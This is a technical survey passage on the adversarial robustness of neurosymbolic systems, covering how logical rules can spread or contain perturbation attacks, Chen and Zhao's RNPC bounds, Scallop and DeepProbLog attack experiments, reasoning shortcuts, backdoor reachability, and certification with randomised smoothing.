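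Without the rule, the most probable reading is (1, 4), with probability 0.9 × 0.251 = 0.2259. The rule allows only (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). To condition on the rule, the system sets the probability of every other reading to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, Z, so that they add up to 1. The reading (2, 3) has probability 0.1 × 0.2497 = 0.0250, and (3, 2) and (4, 1) have probability zero. Z is therefore 0.2259 + 0.0250 = 0.2509, and the probability of (1, 4) rises to 0.2259 / 0.2509 = 0.90.

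Now suppose an attacker changes the first image slightly and the network's probabilities for it swap, to 0.1 for the digit 1 and 0.9 for the digit 2. The second image stays the same.

| | Answer without the rule | Answer with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | (1, 4), probability 0.23 | (1, 4), probability 0.90 |
| First image attacked | (2, 4), probability 0.23 | (2, 3), probability 0.90 |

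The rule is true of these images, but adding it makes the system get both digits wrong instead of one, with four times the confidence. Without the rule, the system reads the digits as (2, 4). That reading violates the rule, so the system switches to the most probable reading that satisfies it, which is (2, 3).

Teso concludes that making one network robust is not enough, because an error in any other network can spread through the rule. An attacker who knows the rules could also change a chosen concept indirectly, by attacking whichever connected image is easiest to alter. Teso therefore argues for making the whole system robust, but expects this training to require a lot of computation in complex systems.

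The example depends on the second image being almost unreadable. If the network instead gives that image a probability of 0.97 of being 4 and 0.01 for each other digit, the same attack on the first image leaves (1, 4) with probability 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.097 and (2, 3) with 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. Conditioning on the rule raises the probability of (1, 4) to 0.92, so the rule corrects the attacked digit. Without the rule, the answer would still be (2, 4). With these probabilities for the attacked image, the rule corrects the error if the network assigns the second image a probability of being 4 that is more than nine times its probability of being 3, and spreads the error if the ratio is below nine.

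A system can also use a rule to reject an input instead of repairing the answer. In Teso's example, the unconstrained reading (2, 4) violates the rule, a sign of an error. *Multi-concept adversarial attacks* (2021) describes earlier work that uses logical constraints of this kind to detect and reject adversarial examples. The check fails if the attacker can change the input to produce a wrong reading that the rule permits.

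### Summing over worlds cannot enlarge a change

Comparing the two results requires a measure of how far a distribution has moved. The total variation distance between two distributions p and q is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV(p, q) = ½ × (|p(c_1) − q(c_1)| + |p(c_2) − q(c_2)| + …).

The total variation distance between p and q ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. When the probabilities of the first digit change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), the distance is ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to the same event, where an event is any set of outcomes.

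Chen and Zhao's theorem concerns neural probabilistic circuits (NPCs), which Chen, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025). An NPC first uses a network to recognise an image's attributes, which are concepts with several possible values, such as the colour, shape and symbol of a traffic sign. A probabilistic circuit, a graph of weighted sums and products, then represents the joint distribution of attributes and classes. Designers can learn the circuit from data or build it from rules. Two passes through it give the probability of a class for any combination of attributes. For instance, a red circle with a slash makes "no entry" very likely.

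The NPC combines the two parts by summing over all combinations a of attribute values:

p(y | x) = the sum of p(a | x) × p(y | a) over all a.

This assumes that the attributes contain everything in the image that matters for the class, and that they are independent of one another given the image, so p(a | x) is the product of the separate attribute probabilities.

The proof that the sum cannot enlarge a change takes a few lines. Let x' be the attacked image. For each class y,

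|p(y | x) − p(y | x')| ≤ the sum of |p(a | x) − p(a | x')| × p(y | a) over all a.

Now add these inequalities over all classes and halve both sides. The left side becomes the total variation distance between the two class distributions. On the right, the factors p(y | a) add up to 1 for each a, which leaves the distance between the two attribute distributions. Hence

change in the class distribution ≤ change in the attribute distribution.

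The result is even easier to see if each combination belongs to exactly one class. "The sum is 7" is then the same event as "the digits are (0, 7), (1, 6), …", so every event about answers is also an event about worlds. The largest change over a smaller collection of events cannot exceed the largest change over all of them. Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues (2025) prove the general fact this way in *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks*. The theorem therefore also covers DeepProbLog's addition task, where every pair of digits is allowed and has exactly one sum.

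Chen and Zhao also show that the change in the joint attribute distribution is at most the sum of the changes in the separate attributes. Because the attributes are independent given the image, replacing their distributions one at a time moves the joint distribution at each step by exactly that attribute's change. If five digits start out certain and an attack lowers the probability of each correct value to 0.9, each digit's distribution changes by 0.1. The bound is then 0.5, and the true change in the joint distribution is 1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41.

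### Conditioning on a rule can enlarge it

The NPC also divides when it computes p(y | a), but both numbers in that division come from the circuit, and an attacker who can only alter the image cannot change the circuit. In Teso's system, Z depends on the network's output for the image, so the theorem does not apply.

Alman and colleagues prove that conditioning on an event of probability Z turns a change of TV into one of at most 2 × TV / Z. A slightly different argument removes the factor of 2. Let p and q be the distributions over worlds before and after the attack, and let Z_p and Z_q be the probabilities they give to the rule. Suppose Z_p is at least as large as Z_q (otherwise swap the two). For each world c that obeys the rule,

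p(c)/Z_p − q(c)/Z_q ≤ (p(c) − q(c)) / Z_p,

because dividing q(c) by the larger number Z_p makes it no larger. The total variation distance equals the total probability lost by the worlds whose probability falls. Adding up these losses gives

change after conditioning ≤ change before conditioning / Z_p.

A small example reaches this bound. Suppose a network gives an image probabilities of 0.97 for 3, 0.02 for 1 and 0.01 for 2, and a rule excludes 3. Then Z is 0.03, and conditioning gives 1 a probability of 0.67 and 2 a probability of 0.33. If an attack moves 0.01 from 1 to 2, the two probabilities swap and the answer changes. The change of 0.01 in the network's output becomes a change of 0.01 / 0.03 = 0.33 after conditioning. This amplification can occur when the network gives almost all its probability to digits the rule excludes, because the answer then depends on probabilities that were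 almost zero.

In Teso's example, the attack changes the distribution over pairs of digits by 0.8 with or without the rule, even though Z is only about 0.25 and the bound would allow any change. Without the rule, the attack leaves the second digit's distribution unchanged, but with the rule, the probability that the unaltered second image shows a 4 falls from 0.90 to 0.10. So a rule can do harm in two ways, by magnifying a small change and by passing a large one on to concepts that the attacker did not touch.

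### A bounded change can still flip an answer

Chen and Zhao conclude that adding a probabilistic circuit does not affect a system's robustness, but their theorem shows only that the circuit cannot move the class distribution further than the joint attribute distribution moves. If an attack makes the network read a 6 as a 9 with near certainty, the attribute distribution changes by almost 1, so the theorem allows the answer to change completely.

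A small change in the probabilities can reverse a close decision. If each class probability changes by at most δ, the gap between the leading class and a rival can shrink by up to 2δ, so the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same only if the lead was greater than 2δ. For example, changes of 0.03 can turn probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 into 0.49 and 0.51.

The theorem as stated also averages the worst change over all images. An average of 0.01 could mean that every answer distribution moves slightly, or that one image in a hundred flips completely and the rest don't move. But the inequalities in the proof hold for each image separately, so they could support a certificate. A verifier would have to bound how much each attribute's distribution can change within the ball, add up these bounds, and check that the total is less than half the top class's lead over the runner-up. The total may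 overestimate the possible change, because the perturbation that most disturbs the colour may not be the one that most disturbs the shape.

### Combinations that lie far apart

Chen and Zhao's second contribution is RNPC, a robust variant of the NPC designed to give the right answer even when the network predicts some attributes incorrectly. It uses the same trained network and circuit and differs only in how it combines their outputs.

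RNPC relies on most combinations of attributes never occurring. The Hamming distance between two combinations is the number of attributes on which they differ, so the digit strings 637 and 968 are at distance 3, and 637 and 937 at distance 1. Let d_min be the smallest distance between two common combinations that belong to different classes. The correction radius, which is unrelated to the perturbation radius epsilon, is

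r = floor((d_min − 1) / 2),

where "floor" means rounding down. Each class has a neighbourhood that contains its own common combinations and all uncommon ones within r changes of them. Neighbourhoods of different classes can't overlap. If one combination were within r changes of two classes, those classes would be at most 2r apart, which is less than d_min. The same formula gives the number of wrong symbols that an error-correcting code can repair.

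The NPC weights each combination separately, whereas RNPC first adds up the probability of each whole neighbourhood. This is class-wise integration:

score(y) = the sum, over all classes k, of p(a in the neighbourhood of k | x) × S(y, k),

where S(y, k) is the sum of p(y | a) over the common combinations a of class k. Dividing the scores by their total turns them into probabilities.

Suppose there are ten permitted three-digit strings, including 637 and 968, and any two of them differ in every position. An attack alters the first digit of an image showing 637, and the network now gives that digit a probability of 0.95 for 9 and 0.05 for 6. It gives the second digit 0.90 for 3 and 0.01 for 6, and the third 0.90 for 7 and 0.01 for 8. The most probable string is now 937, which is not permitted and never occurred in training, so the circuit may give the correct class little probability. RNPC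 counts 937 towards 637 because the two strings differ in only one digit. The neighbourhood of 637 has a total probability of 0.82 and that of 968 only 0.02, so RNPC still predicts the correct sum, 16.

As with Teso's readable second image, the unaltered digits provide enough evidence to outweigh the attacked one. With a correction radius of 0 and one permitted string per class, RNPC would condition on the rule that the string is one of the ten. With a larger radius, it tolerates strings that break this rule slightly. But RNPC divides its scores by a total that depends on the image, so the simple theorem about sums no longer applies.

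Chen and Zhao compare the two systems theoretically, but their comparison does not show that RNPC is more robust. They assume that the network satisfies differential privacy, a property obtained by adding noise. Here it ensures that the probability of each attribute combination changes by at most a fraction α of itself within the ball. They derive from this that RNPC's answer changes by at most α. Their bound for the NPC is α times half the number of combinations, which is 50,000α for five digits.

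This gap comes from a loose step in the derivation. Chen and Zhao allow every combination's probability to change by α, but under their assumption it can change by at most α times its own value. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the absolute changes add up to at most α, and the total variation distance is at most α/2, which is smaller than the bound for RNPC. Their example in which both bounds are reached violates the assumption, because a combination with probability zero before the attack has a positive probability afterwards. Since these are all upper bounds, the corrected comparison does not show that the NPC is more robust either, so the case for RNPC depends on the experiments.

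### Four datasets built for separation

Chen and Zhao built four datasets in which combinations from different classes differ in at least three attributes. For the two datasets of digits, they chose ten strings and generated images of only those. CelebA-Syn contains synthetic faces with ten combinations of eight attributes, such as hair colour and glasses. GTSRB-Sub is a subset of a collection of German traffic sign photographs, grouped into four classes. The accuracies in the table are for unchanged images.

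| Dataset | Attributes | d_min | Correction radius | NPC accuracy | RNPC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add3 | 3 digits | 3 | 1 | 99.32% | 99.37% |
| MNIST-Add5 | 5 digits | 5 | 2 | 99.40% | 99.51% |
| CelebA-Syn | 8 facial attributes | 4 | 1 | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| GTSRB-Sub | colour, shape, symbol, text | 3 | 1 | 99.57% | 99.49% |

The main attack used 50 steps of projected gradient descent to try to make the network misread one chosen attribute. At an L-infinity radius of 0.11, it reduced accuracy on the attacked digit almost to zero. On MNIST-Add5, the NPC's accuracy on the sum fell below 40 per cent, while RNPC's stayed above 80 per cent. Because both use the same network and circuit, the difference must come from class-wise integration. RNPC was also clearly ahead on MNIST-Add3, but the two performed almost equally well on the synthetic faces.

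The researchers also compared both systems with two concept bottleneck models, which likewise predict concepts first and then the class. One computes the class with a linear layer and the other with learned logical rules. Both bottleneck models were less robust than the NPC to this attack on the digits and faces, at every radius tested.

RNPC had its greatest advantage when the number of attacked digits did not exceed the correction radius. It beat the best of the other models by up to 45 percentage points on MNIST-Add3 with one digit attacked, and by 37 points on MNIST-Add5 with two. With more attacked digits, the advantage tended to shrink.

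The digit datasets suit this method unusually well. MNIST-Add5 uses only 10 of the 100,000 possible strings, and no two share a digit in any position. A system that reads any one digit correctly can therefore identify the whole string and its sum without adding. If the dataset used all 100,000 strings, changing one digit would change the sum, so d_min would be 1, the correction radius would be 0 and RNPC could not correct any misread digit. The original traffic-sign collection, before Chen and Zhao selected and grouped its classes, also has a correction radius of 0.

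The researchers varied RNPC's correction radius on MNIST-Add5. Accuracy under attack was highest at a radius of 2, the value that the formula gives. At a radius of 5, each neighbourhood contains every possible string, so the image no longer affects the answer. Accuracy was then 29.9 per cent with or without an attack, because three of the ten strings have the same sum.

The attacks were also not adapted to RNPC. They tried to make the network misread particular digits in any way, but an attacker who knows how RNPC works would aim for one specific wrong string. To turn 63746 into 09531, for example, the attacker would try to push each digit towards the one in the same position in the second string, so that the errors support the same wrong class. Chen and Zhao attacked up to five digits at once but did not coordinate the wrong values. The figure of more than 80 per cent therefore probably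 overstates RNPC's robustness against an attacker who targets its final answer, just as early results overstated the robustness of many image defences that researchers later broke.

### Traffic signs: one attack disturbs several attributes

On the traffic signs, RNPC did no better than the NPC. Both were more robust than the two bottleneck models at small perturbation radii, but this lead gradually disappeared as the radius grew. When Chen and Zhao attacked a single attribute, the network's accuracy on the other attributes also fell sharply, an effect they call attack propagation. With a correction radius of 1, RNPC is designed to tolerate one misread attribute, so an attack that disturbs two or more can defeat it.

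They attribute this to the network learning to use one attribute as a clue to another. In this dataset diamond-shaped signs are always white, so a network can partly judge whether a sign is white from its shape. An attack on one of the two attributes may then alter features that the network uses for both. This spread happens inside the perception step, before any rule applies, so robust reasoning alone can't prevent it. *Multi-concept adversarial attacks* notes that a perturbation aimed at one concept classifier may affect others even when the concepts are unrelated.

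The independence assumption does not rule this out. It lets the system multiply the attribute probabilities for a given image, but those probabilities depend on the same pixels, so a single perturbation can shift them all.

Chen and Zhao tried adversarial training as a remedy, aiming each attack at a randomly chosen attribute. Afterward, attacks on one attribute reduced accuracy on the others much less, and both the NPC and RNPC became more robust than the bottleneck models at every radius tested. Adversarial training also makes each attribute harder to attack directly, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the attributes.

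They also suggest increasing the distance between classes. One way is to add new attributes, which requires people to label more data. A simpler way is to repeat an existing attribute, which nominally increases the Hamming distance. But if the same network output supplies both copies, an attack that changes one also changes the other, so the repetition adds no protection. Even with separate networks, the copies may share weaknesses, since adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained on similar data.

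*Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) searches for inputs on which a network violates a known rule about which concepts are sufficient for a class, rather than inputs that only change the predicted class. Retraining on these inputs improved robustness and gave promising results on biased data, where a network is most likely to learn to rely on a false clue, such as shape when judging colour.

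## Scallop and DeepProbLog under attack

Chen and Zhao designed RNPC to tolerate misread concepts, but most neurosymbolic systems have no such safeguard. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary rules help against an attacker. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) attacked the inputs of systems written in Scallop, a language that combines networks with logical rules much as DeepProbLog does. Corallo and colleagues tampered with the training data of DeepProbLog systems.

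### Scallop and its neural counterparts

Two digit images can show eight ordered pairs that add up to 7, such as (3, 4) and (2, 5). Scallop treats each pair as one "proof" of the answer 7, meaning a derivation rather than a proof of robustness. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all eight proofs, while Scallop keeps only the k most probable. If the three most probable have probabilities of 0.80, 0.06 and 0.03, and the other five total 0.02, then with k = 3 Scallop gives the sum 7 a probability of 0.89 instead of 0.91. Keeping fewer proofs reduces computation, which matters in larger problems, where the number of proofs grows quickly.

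For each task, Richards and colleagues built a Scallop system and a purely neural one around the same perception network. In the digit tasks, the neural system ended in a small two-layer network that had to learn to add or count from examples, while the Scallop system used a program instead. The attacker knew the whole system, including the program, and followed the system's gradient for a fixed number of steps within an L-infinity radius. Attack success is again the share of the original accuracy that the attack removed. Ranges in the table cover different values of k.

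| Task | Radius and steps | Accuracy, neural | Accuracy, Scallop | Attack success, neural | Attack success, Scallop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the 3s and 4s, 2 images | 0.03, 100 | 99.4% | 99.3% | 5.4% | 3.2–3.6% |
| Count the 3s and 4s, 3 images | 0.03, 100 | 98.8% | 98.7–98.9% | 10.0% | 4.5–5.0% |
| Count the 3s and 4s, 5 images | 0.03, 100 | 97.5% | 98.1–98.5% | 31.4% | 7.1–9.0% |
| Sum of 2 digits | 0.03, 100 | 98.4% | 98.6% | 8.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
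| Sum of 3 digits | 0.03, 100 | 97.5% | 97.8% | 18.1% | 6.6–6.7% |
| Sum of 5 digits | 0.03, 100 | 28.3% | 96.3–96.8% | 99.1% | 10.4–11.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.03, 100 | 77.2% | 70.8–71.5% | 97.2% | 94.3–97.3% |
| Leaf identification | 0.007, 200 | 86.3% | 80.9–85.0% | 60.0% | 67.9–78.6% |
| Spoken words | 0.001, 200 | 86.2% | 84.8–87.7% | 66.4% | 81.0–86.9% |
| Pathfinder | 0.03, 10 | 72.6% | 72.7–73.4% | 71.3% | 97.1–99.0% |

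The rates are not comparable across tasks because the attack radius differs. On leaves, for instance, the attack always succeeded at a radius of 0.03, so the researchers lowered the radius until the systems showed some robustness.

### Why counting became more robust

Counting 3s and 4s in five images is the fairest test, because both systems did it well before the attack. The attack removed 31 per cent of the neural system's accuracy and 7 to 9 per cent of Scallop's. The five-digit sum is a less fair test, because the neural system had not learned the task and was only 28 per cent accurate before the attack. It lost 99 per cent of that accuracy, while Scallop lost 10 to 11 per cent of its own.

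A rough calculation suggests that Scallop is more robust because its program does the counting, whereas the neural system has to learn to count, which adds a second fragile component. If the attack independently spoils the reading of each image with probability p, and one spoiled reading is enough to change the count, it succeeds on n images with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Scallop's rate of about 3.4 per cent on two images implies that p is about 1.7 per cent, which predicts 5 per cent for three images and 8 per cent for five. Both predictions fall within the measured ranges. The same calculation for the neural system predicts 13 per cent for five images, less than half the measured rate. Scallop's digit reader is still fragile, and every extra image gives the attacker another chance to change the count.

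The attack's success rates are lower bounds on what a better attack could achieve. But fog, blur and similar corruptions, which use no gradient, showed the same pattern. On five images, they reduced the neural counter's accuracy by 28 per cent and Scallop's by 13 to 15 per cent. This suggests that Scallop's advantage did not arise merely because the program weakened the attack's gradient, as happened in many image defences that later broke. Scallop also kept its advantage when the researchers repeated the three-image test with a quarter of the training data. Both systems were then 97.8 per cent accurate on average, and the attack succeeded at rates of 12.0 per cent against the neural system and 7.5 per cent against Scallop.

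However, the radius is small for MNIST. Mądry and colleagues attacked digits with a radius of 0.3, ten times as large, at which a conventionally trained network has almost no accuracy.

### Rules that gave no protection

On CIFAR-10, the Scallop system predicted eleven concepts, such as "has wheels" and "is an animal", and used a table of rules to turn them into a class. It was about six percentage points less accurate than the plain network, and the attack defeated both almost completely. In the table, a dog is an animal and a mammal, and a cat is both of these and also has retractable claws. An attacker can therefore turn a dog into a cat by changing one concept, so the correction radius, as RNPC defines it, is 0.

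Rules made leaf identification and speech recognition easier to attack. The neural speech system chose one of 13 words, whereas the Scallop system predicted which of 24 phonemes filled each of six slots. At k = 15, the Scallop system was slightly more accurate than the neural system before the attack, but the attack removed 85 per cent of its accuracy and 66 per cent of the neural system's. A plausible reason is that a word depends on several phonemes and the attacker can target the weakest. The experiment cannot confirm this because the two speech systems also used different training losses.

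Results for concept bottleneck models are similarly mixed. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) attacked these models on generated images of birds. They resisted attacks on an image's latent representation better than a standard classifier did, but were weaker against attacks on its concepts. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) also found standard concept bottleneck models highly vulnerable at the concept level. Adding a training term that rewards stability made them much more robust, with little loss of accuracy.

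### Pathfinder and the single dot

In the Pathfinder task, a system has to decide whether a dashed line joins two dots in a 32-by-32-pixel image. The Scallop network gives each of the 1,024 pixels a probability of being a dot, and each of the 1,984 pairs of neighbouring pixels a probability of being connected. The program then looks for a chain of connections between dots.

Richards and colleagues plotted these probabilities and found that the network had built the same small circuit of connections in the same region of every picture instead of tracing the lines. It gave its answer by turning one dot on or off, so the program only passed on a yes-or-no result that the network had already computed. Accuracy did not reveal this, because the neural and Scallop systems were both right about 73 per cent of the time. Under attack, the neural system lost 71 per cent of its accuracy and the Scallop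 systems lost 97 to 99 per cent.

Richards and colleagues link the shortcut to the vulnerability. This is plausible, because an attacker needs to change only one dot instead of breaking a path. But they had no Scallop system that traced the lines to compare it with. The leaf and speech systems were also more vulnerable than their neural counterparts, though the researchers reported no shortcut in them.

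### How many wrong readings fit the answers

Pathfinder is an example of the reasoning shortcuts described earlier, in which wrong concepts lead to right answers. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a shortcut precisely as a concept reader that fits the training answers as well as any reader can, although its concepts differ from the true ones. More training of the same kind cannot remove the shortcut, because it already has the best possible score.

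The definition makes it possible to count shortcuts. Let g be the true concepts in an input, α(g) the concepts that the network reads, and β(c) the answer that the rules derive from concepts c. If the network always gives the same reading for the same true concepts, the number of perfect solutions is the number of maps α for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

One of these maps is the correct reading and all the others are shortcuts.

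Suppose a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. There are four possible situations: neither, only a red light, only a pedestrian, or both. The network must label "neither" correctly, because any other label would make the car stop. It can give each of the remaining three situations any of those three labels, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 solutions that always produce the right action. One of them labels every situation correctly, and the other 26 are shortcuts. Extra images do not rule out the shortcuts, because they also produce the right action in every situation.

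One of the 26 shortcuts swaps pedestrians and red lights. A car with this shortcut drives correctly, but if someone reuses its network in an ambulance, which is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. In a later overview, Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts also undermine verification. A proof that the car always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is true applies only to whatever the network has learned to label as a pedestrian. A certificate that the final answer stays the same is still valid, because it does not depend on what the concepts mean.

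Shortcuts are common in experiments. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on sums of two digits, with every pair of digits in the data, until they had 30 nearly perfect models. Of these models, 97 per cent learned a shortcut when one network read both images together, and none did when the network read each image separately. Reading the images separately did not prevent shortcuts when the training data contained only 16 of the 100 pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The system could then exchange even digits for odd ones and still get the sums right. On a scale from 0 to 100, DeepProbLog scored 85 for its sums and 0.1 for its digits.

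### Remedies and their cost

Labels for the concepts are the most direct remedy, but adding them to the even-and-odd task left DeepProbLog's digit score at 0.1. The score rose to 88 when the researchers also rewarded the network for using all the digits, and to 96 when the network also had to reconstruct the images. On real driving scenes, concept labels raised the concept score from 39 to 61 but lowered the score for the car's actions from 71 to 68. In a small arithmetic test, training on sums and products together gave nearly perfect digits, because few wrong readings satisfy both kinds of rule.

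Later methods try to use fewer labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) ties each concept to a few labelled examples and reports better concepts on digits, geometric patterns and driving scenes. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) explains why a few labels can be enough. A sum of 10 has nine possible readings, from 1 + 9 to 9 + 1, and one labelled image of each digit shows which reading matches the pictures. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), Takemura and Inoue reduced shortcuts on variants of MNIST by linking each network output to exactly one logical statement. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) found that background knowledge about concepts helped only when it settled something the answers had left open.

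Where a shortcut remains, a system's probabilities can at least reflect uncertainty about its concepts, but the independence assumption interferes with this. Suppose the only rule is that exactly one of two bits is 1. A system that cannot tell which one should give (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 0.5 each. If it has to treat the bits as independent, it can only give each bit a 0.5 probability of being 1, so (1, 1) gets a probability of 0.25 even though it breaks the rule. The bears method avoids this by averaging several networks trained to find different shortcuts. Their predictions agree on the concepts that the task determines and differ on the rest. According to Marconato and colleagues' overview, 5 to 10 networks are enough in practice.

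Richards and colleagues did not retrain their Pathfinder system with any of these remedies, so it is unknown whether removing the shortcut would have made it more robust.

### Backdoors in the training data

Richards and colleagues also described an attacker who tampers with training data but reported no results for that case. Corallo and colleagues studied such tampering in DeepProbLog. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch in a corner, to some of the training images and changes their labels. The trained system works normally on images without the trigger but gives the attacker's chosen answer on images with it.

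The attacker in this study altered a tenth of the training examples but had no access to the rules or the training procedure. In the two arithmetic tasks, the system had to add or multiply a digit shown in an image and a known digit, which the attacker could not change. In the third task, the system received a picture of a garment and a known second item, and the rules required the two to suit the same season and different parts of the body. In the fourth, it derived a car's actions from 21 concepts in a traffic scene. Each DeepProbLog system had a neural counterpart with the same image encoder and training data.

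The rules limit what a trigger can achieve. In multiplication, a trigger that makes the network read every image as 0 gives the answer 0 whatever the known digit is. No reading gives 13, because 13 is not a product of two digits. For the answer 24, the best the attacker can do is choose a reading such as 6, which works only when the known digit is 4. Corallo and colleagues call this limit the reachability of a target:

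reachability of y = the largest value, over all readings z of the image, of the probability that z and the known item together give y.

Calculating reachability requires only the rules and the frequencies of the known items among the attacked inputs. In the driving task, everything comes from the image, so reachability is 100 per cent if any combination of concepts leads to the target and 0 otherwise.

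| Task and target | Reachability | Attack success, neural | Attack success, DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 0 | 100% | 93–100% | 91–100% |
| Multiplication, 24 | 10% | 80–90% | 7–10% |
| Multiplication, 13 | 0% | 60–89% | 0% |
| Addition, 9 | 11% | 86–100% | 10% |
| Clothing, bag | 81% | 99–100% | 80–82% |
| Clothing, ankle boot | 57% | 98–100% | 55–57% |
| Driving, "stop" | 100% | 52–98% | 48–98% |
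| Driving, "forward" and "stop" together | 0% | 42–100% | 0% |

The ranges cover three triggers: a patch, a slight warping of the image and a faint reflection. A fourth trigger, hidden in the image's frequencies, failed against both kinds of system in the arithmetic tasks.

DeepProbLog's rates follow reachability closely. For the target "bag", the patch almost always worked, except when the known item was another bag, in which case it never did. The network still learned the trigger despite the rules. Images with the patch formed a separate cluster in its internal representation even when the attacker had altered only 1 per cent of the training data. The protection comes from the rules alone, and only when they exclude the attacker's answer. In the driving task, "no action" never occurs in the original data, but the rules allow it, and the patch produced it 99 per cent of the time.

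The reachability bound also assumes that the trigger always makes the network read the same digit. An attacker might plant ten triggers, one for each digit, and choose among them after seeing the known digit. Since every known digit can be paired with another to make 9, the bound for that target sum would rise from about 10 to 100 per cent. The target 13 in multiplication would still be impossible.

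### When any wrong answer will do

The rules helped much less against untargeted attacks, in which the attacker accepts any wrong answer. Corallo and colleagues created these attacks by raising the label of each altered example by one. Against DeepProbLog, the three triggers succeeded 83 to 93 per cent of the time in the addition task and 74 to 78 per cent in the clothing task. In the driving task, DeepProbLog and the plain network did about equally badly. In the addition task, the warping trigger succeeded more often against DeepProbLog (86 per cent) than against the plain network (56 per cent).

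Addition offers no protection because reading the digit as one too high makes the sum one too high. Multiplication seemed safer, with attack success rates of 52, 13 and 1 per cent, which Corallo and colleagues attribute to the large number of possible answers. The choice of labels probably matters too. If the known digit is 4, every product is a multiple of 4, so adding 1 gives an answer that no reading of the other digit can produce. An attacker who instead raised each label by the known digit would imitate a reading that is one too high, as in addition, and would probably succeed much more often.

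The study covers one framework and single-image tasks, and its attacker could alter only the final labels. Someone who could also alter concept labels might directly train the network to misread images. However, *Birds look like cars* (2025) suggests that backdoors could be much easier to discover in concept bottleneck models, because people can compare the predicted concepts with the image. The same should hold for DeepProbLog, where a person could notice that the system had read a clear 7 as 0.

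A certificate against small input changes does not cover this threat. It applies to the finished network and only within a ball around one input, and adding a visible patch usually moves the image far outside that ball. A verifier can correctly certify a backdoored network on an image of a 7, and the network can still classify the same image with the patch as a 0. The certificate rules out a trigger's effect only if the trigger is faint enough to stay within the perturbation radius, and only for that image.

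## Animal recognition with a class hierarchy: certifying perception and reasoning in turn

The experiments on Scallop and DeepProbLog measured how often particular attacks succeed, which gives no lower limit on a system's robustness. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) derived such a limit for what they call a sensing-reasoning pipeline in *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*. The figures below come from later revisions of the paper. One of their tests, PrimateNet, uses a subset of the ImageNet photographs. Several networks detect different classes of primate in the same photograph, and a layer of rules combines their outputs. A typical rule expresses a hierarchy of classes, as in "a cat is an animal". To certify the pipeline, they first bound the probabilities each network can output for inputs within the ball, then carry these ranges through the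 rules.

### Rules with weights

Teso's rule that two digits must sum to 5 was strict, so any reading that broke it had probability zero. Markov logic, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos described in 2006, gives each rule a weight instead. A possible world that breaks a rule becomes less probable but not impossible:

p(world) = exp(total weight of the rules that hold in it) / Z,

where Z, the partition function, is the sum of the exponentials over all worlds. The networks' outputs enter in the same way. If a network gives "cat" a probability of z, the statement "this is a cat" gets the weight ln(z / (1 − z)), so that without any other rules its probability is exactly z.

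Suppose one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and another gives "animal" a probability of 0.1. The rule "a cat is an animal" has a weight of 3, which multiplies the unnormalized probability of every world that satisfies it by e^3, or about 20.

| World | Probability from the networks | After weighting by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and animal | 0.08 | 1.60 |
| Cat but not animal | 0.72 | 0.72 |
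| Animal but not cat | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 3.60 |

Let Z1 be the total for the worlds in which "cat" is true, here 2.32, and Z2 the total for all worlds, here 6.32. The probability of "cat" is Z1 / Z2 = 0.37, so the rule has reversed the first network's answer.

Whether this helps depends on which network was attacked. The rule corrects the error if the photograph shows a truck and the attack raised "cat" to 0.8. But if the photograph shows a cat and the attack lowered "animal" to 0.1, the rule turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The networks' outputs are the same in both cases, so no choice of weight makes the layer right in both.

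### Bounding each network with noise

For the first stage, Yang and colleagues use randomised smoothing, which replaces a network's output for an image with its average output over many noisy copies. The noise adds an independent random amount to every pixel value, drawn from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p be the average probability of a concept over this noise. If an attacker changes the image by at most C in the L2 norm, the new average p' satisfies

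Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − C/σ) ≤ p' ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + C/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. For p = 0.9 and C = σ = 0.25, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.28, and Φ(0.28) is 0.61. The attacker can therefore lower the average to 0.61 at most, or raise it to 0.99.

The formula comes from comparing two clouds of noisy images, one around the original image and one around the altered image, with centres at most C apart. In the worst case, the network detects the concept only on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If 90 per cent of the original cloud lies on that side, the boundary is 1.28σ from the centre. Moving the centre towards the boundary by C reduces this distance to 1.28σ − C, which leaves 61 per cent of the cloud on the detecting side. The argument doesn't depend on the network's size or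 structure, so it also works for networks far too large for branch and bound.

Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise exactly, so the verifier runs the network on a large random sample of noisy copies and computes limits on p that hold with high confidence. Yang and colleagues require 99.9 per cent confidence for the whole pipeline, so with 25 networks, each estimate may fail with a probability of about 0.00004. On a test set of 3,888 images, this still allows about four false certificates on average.

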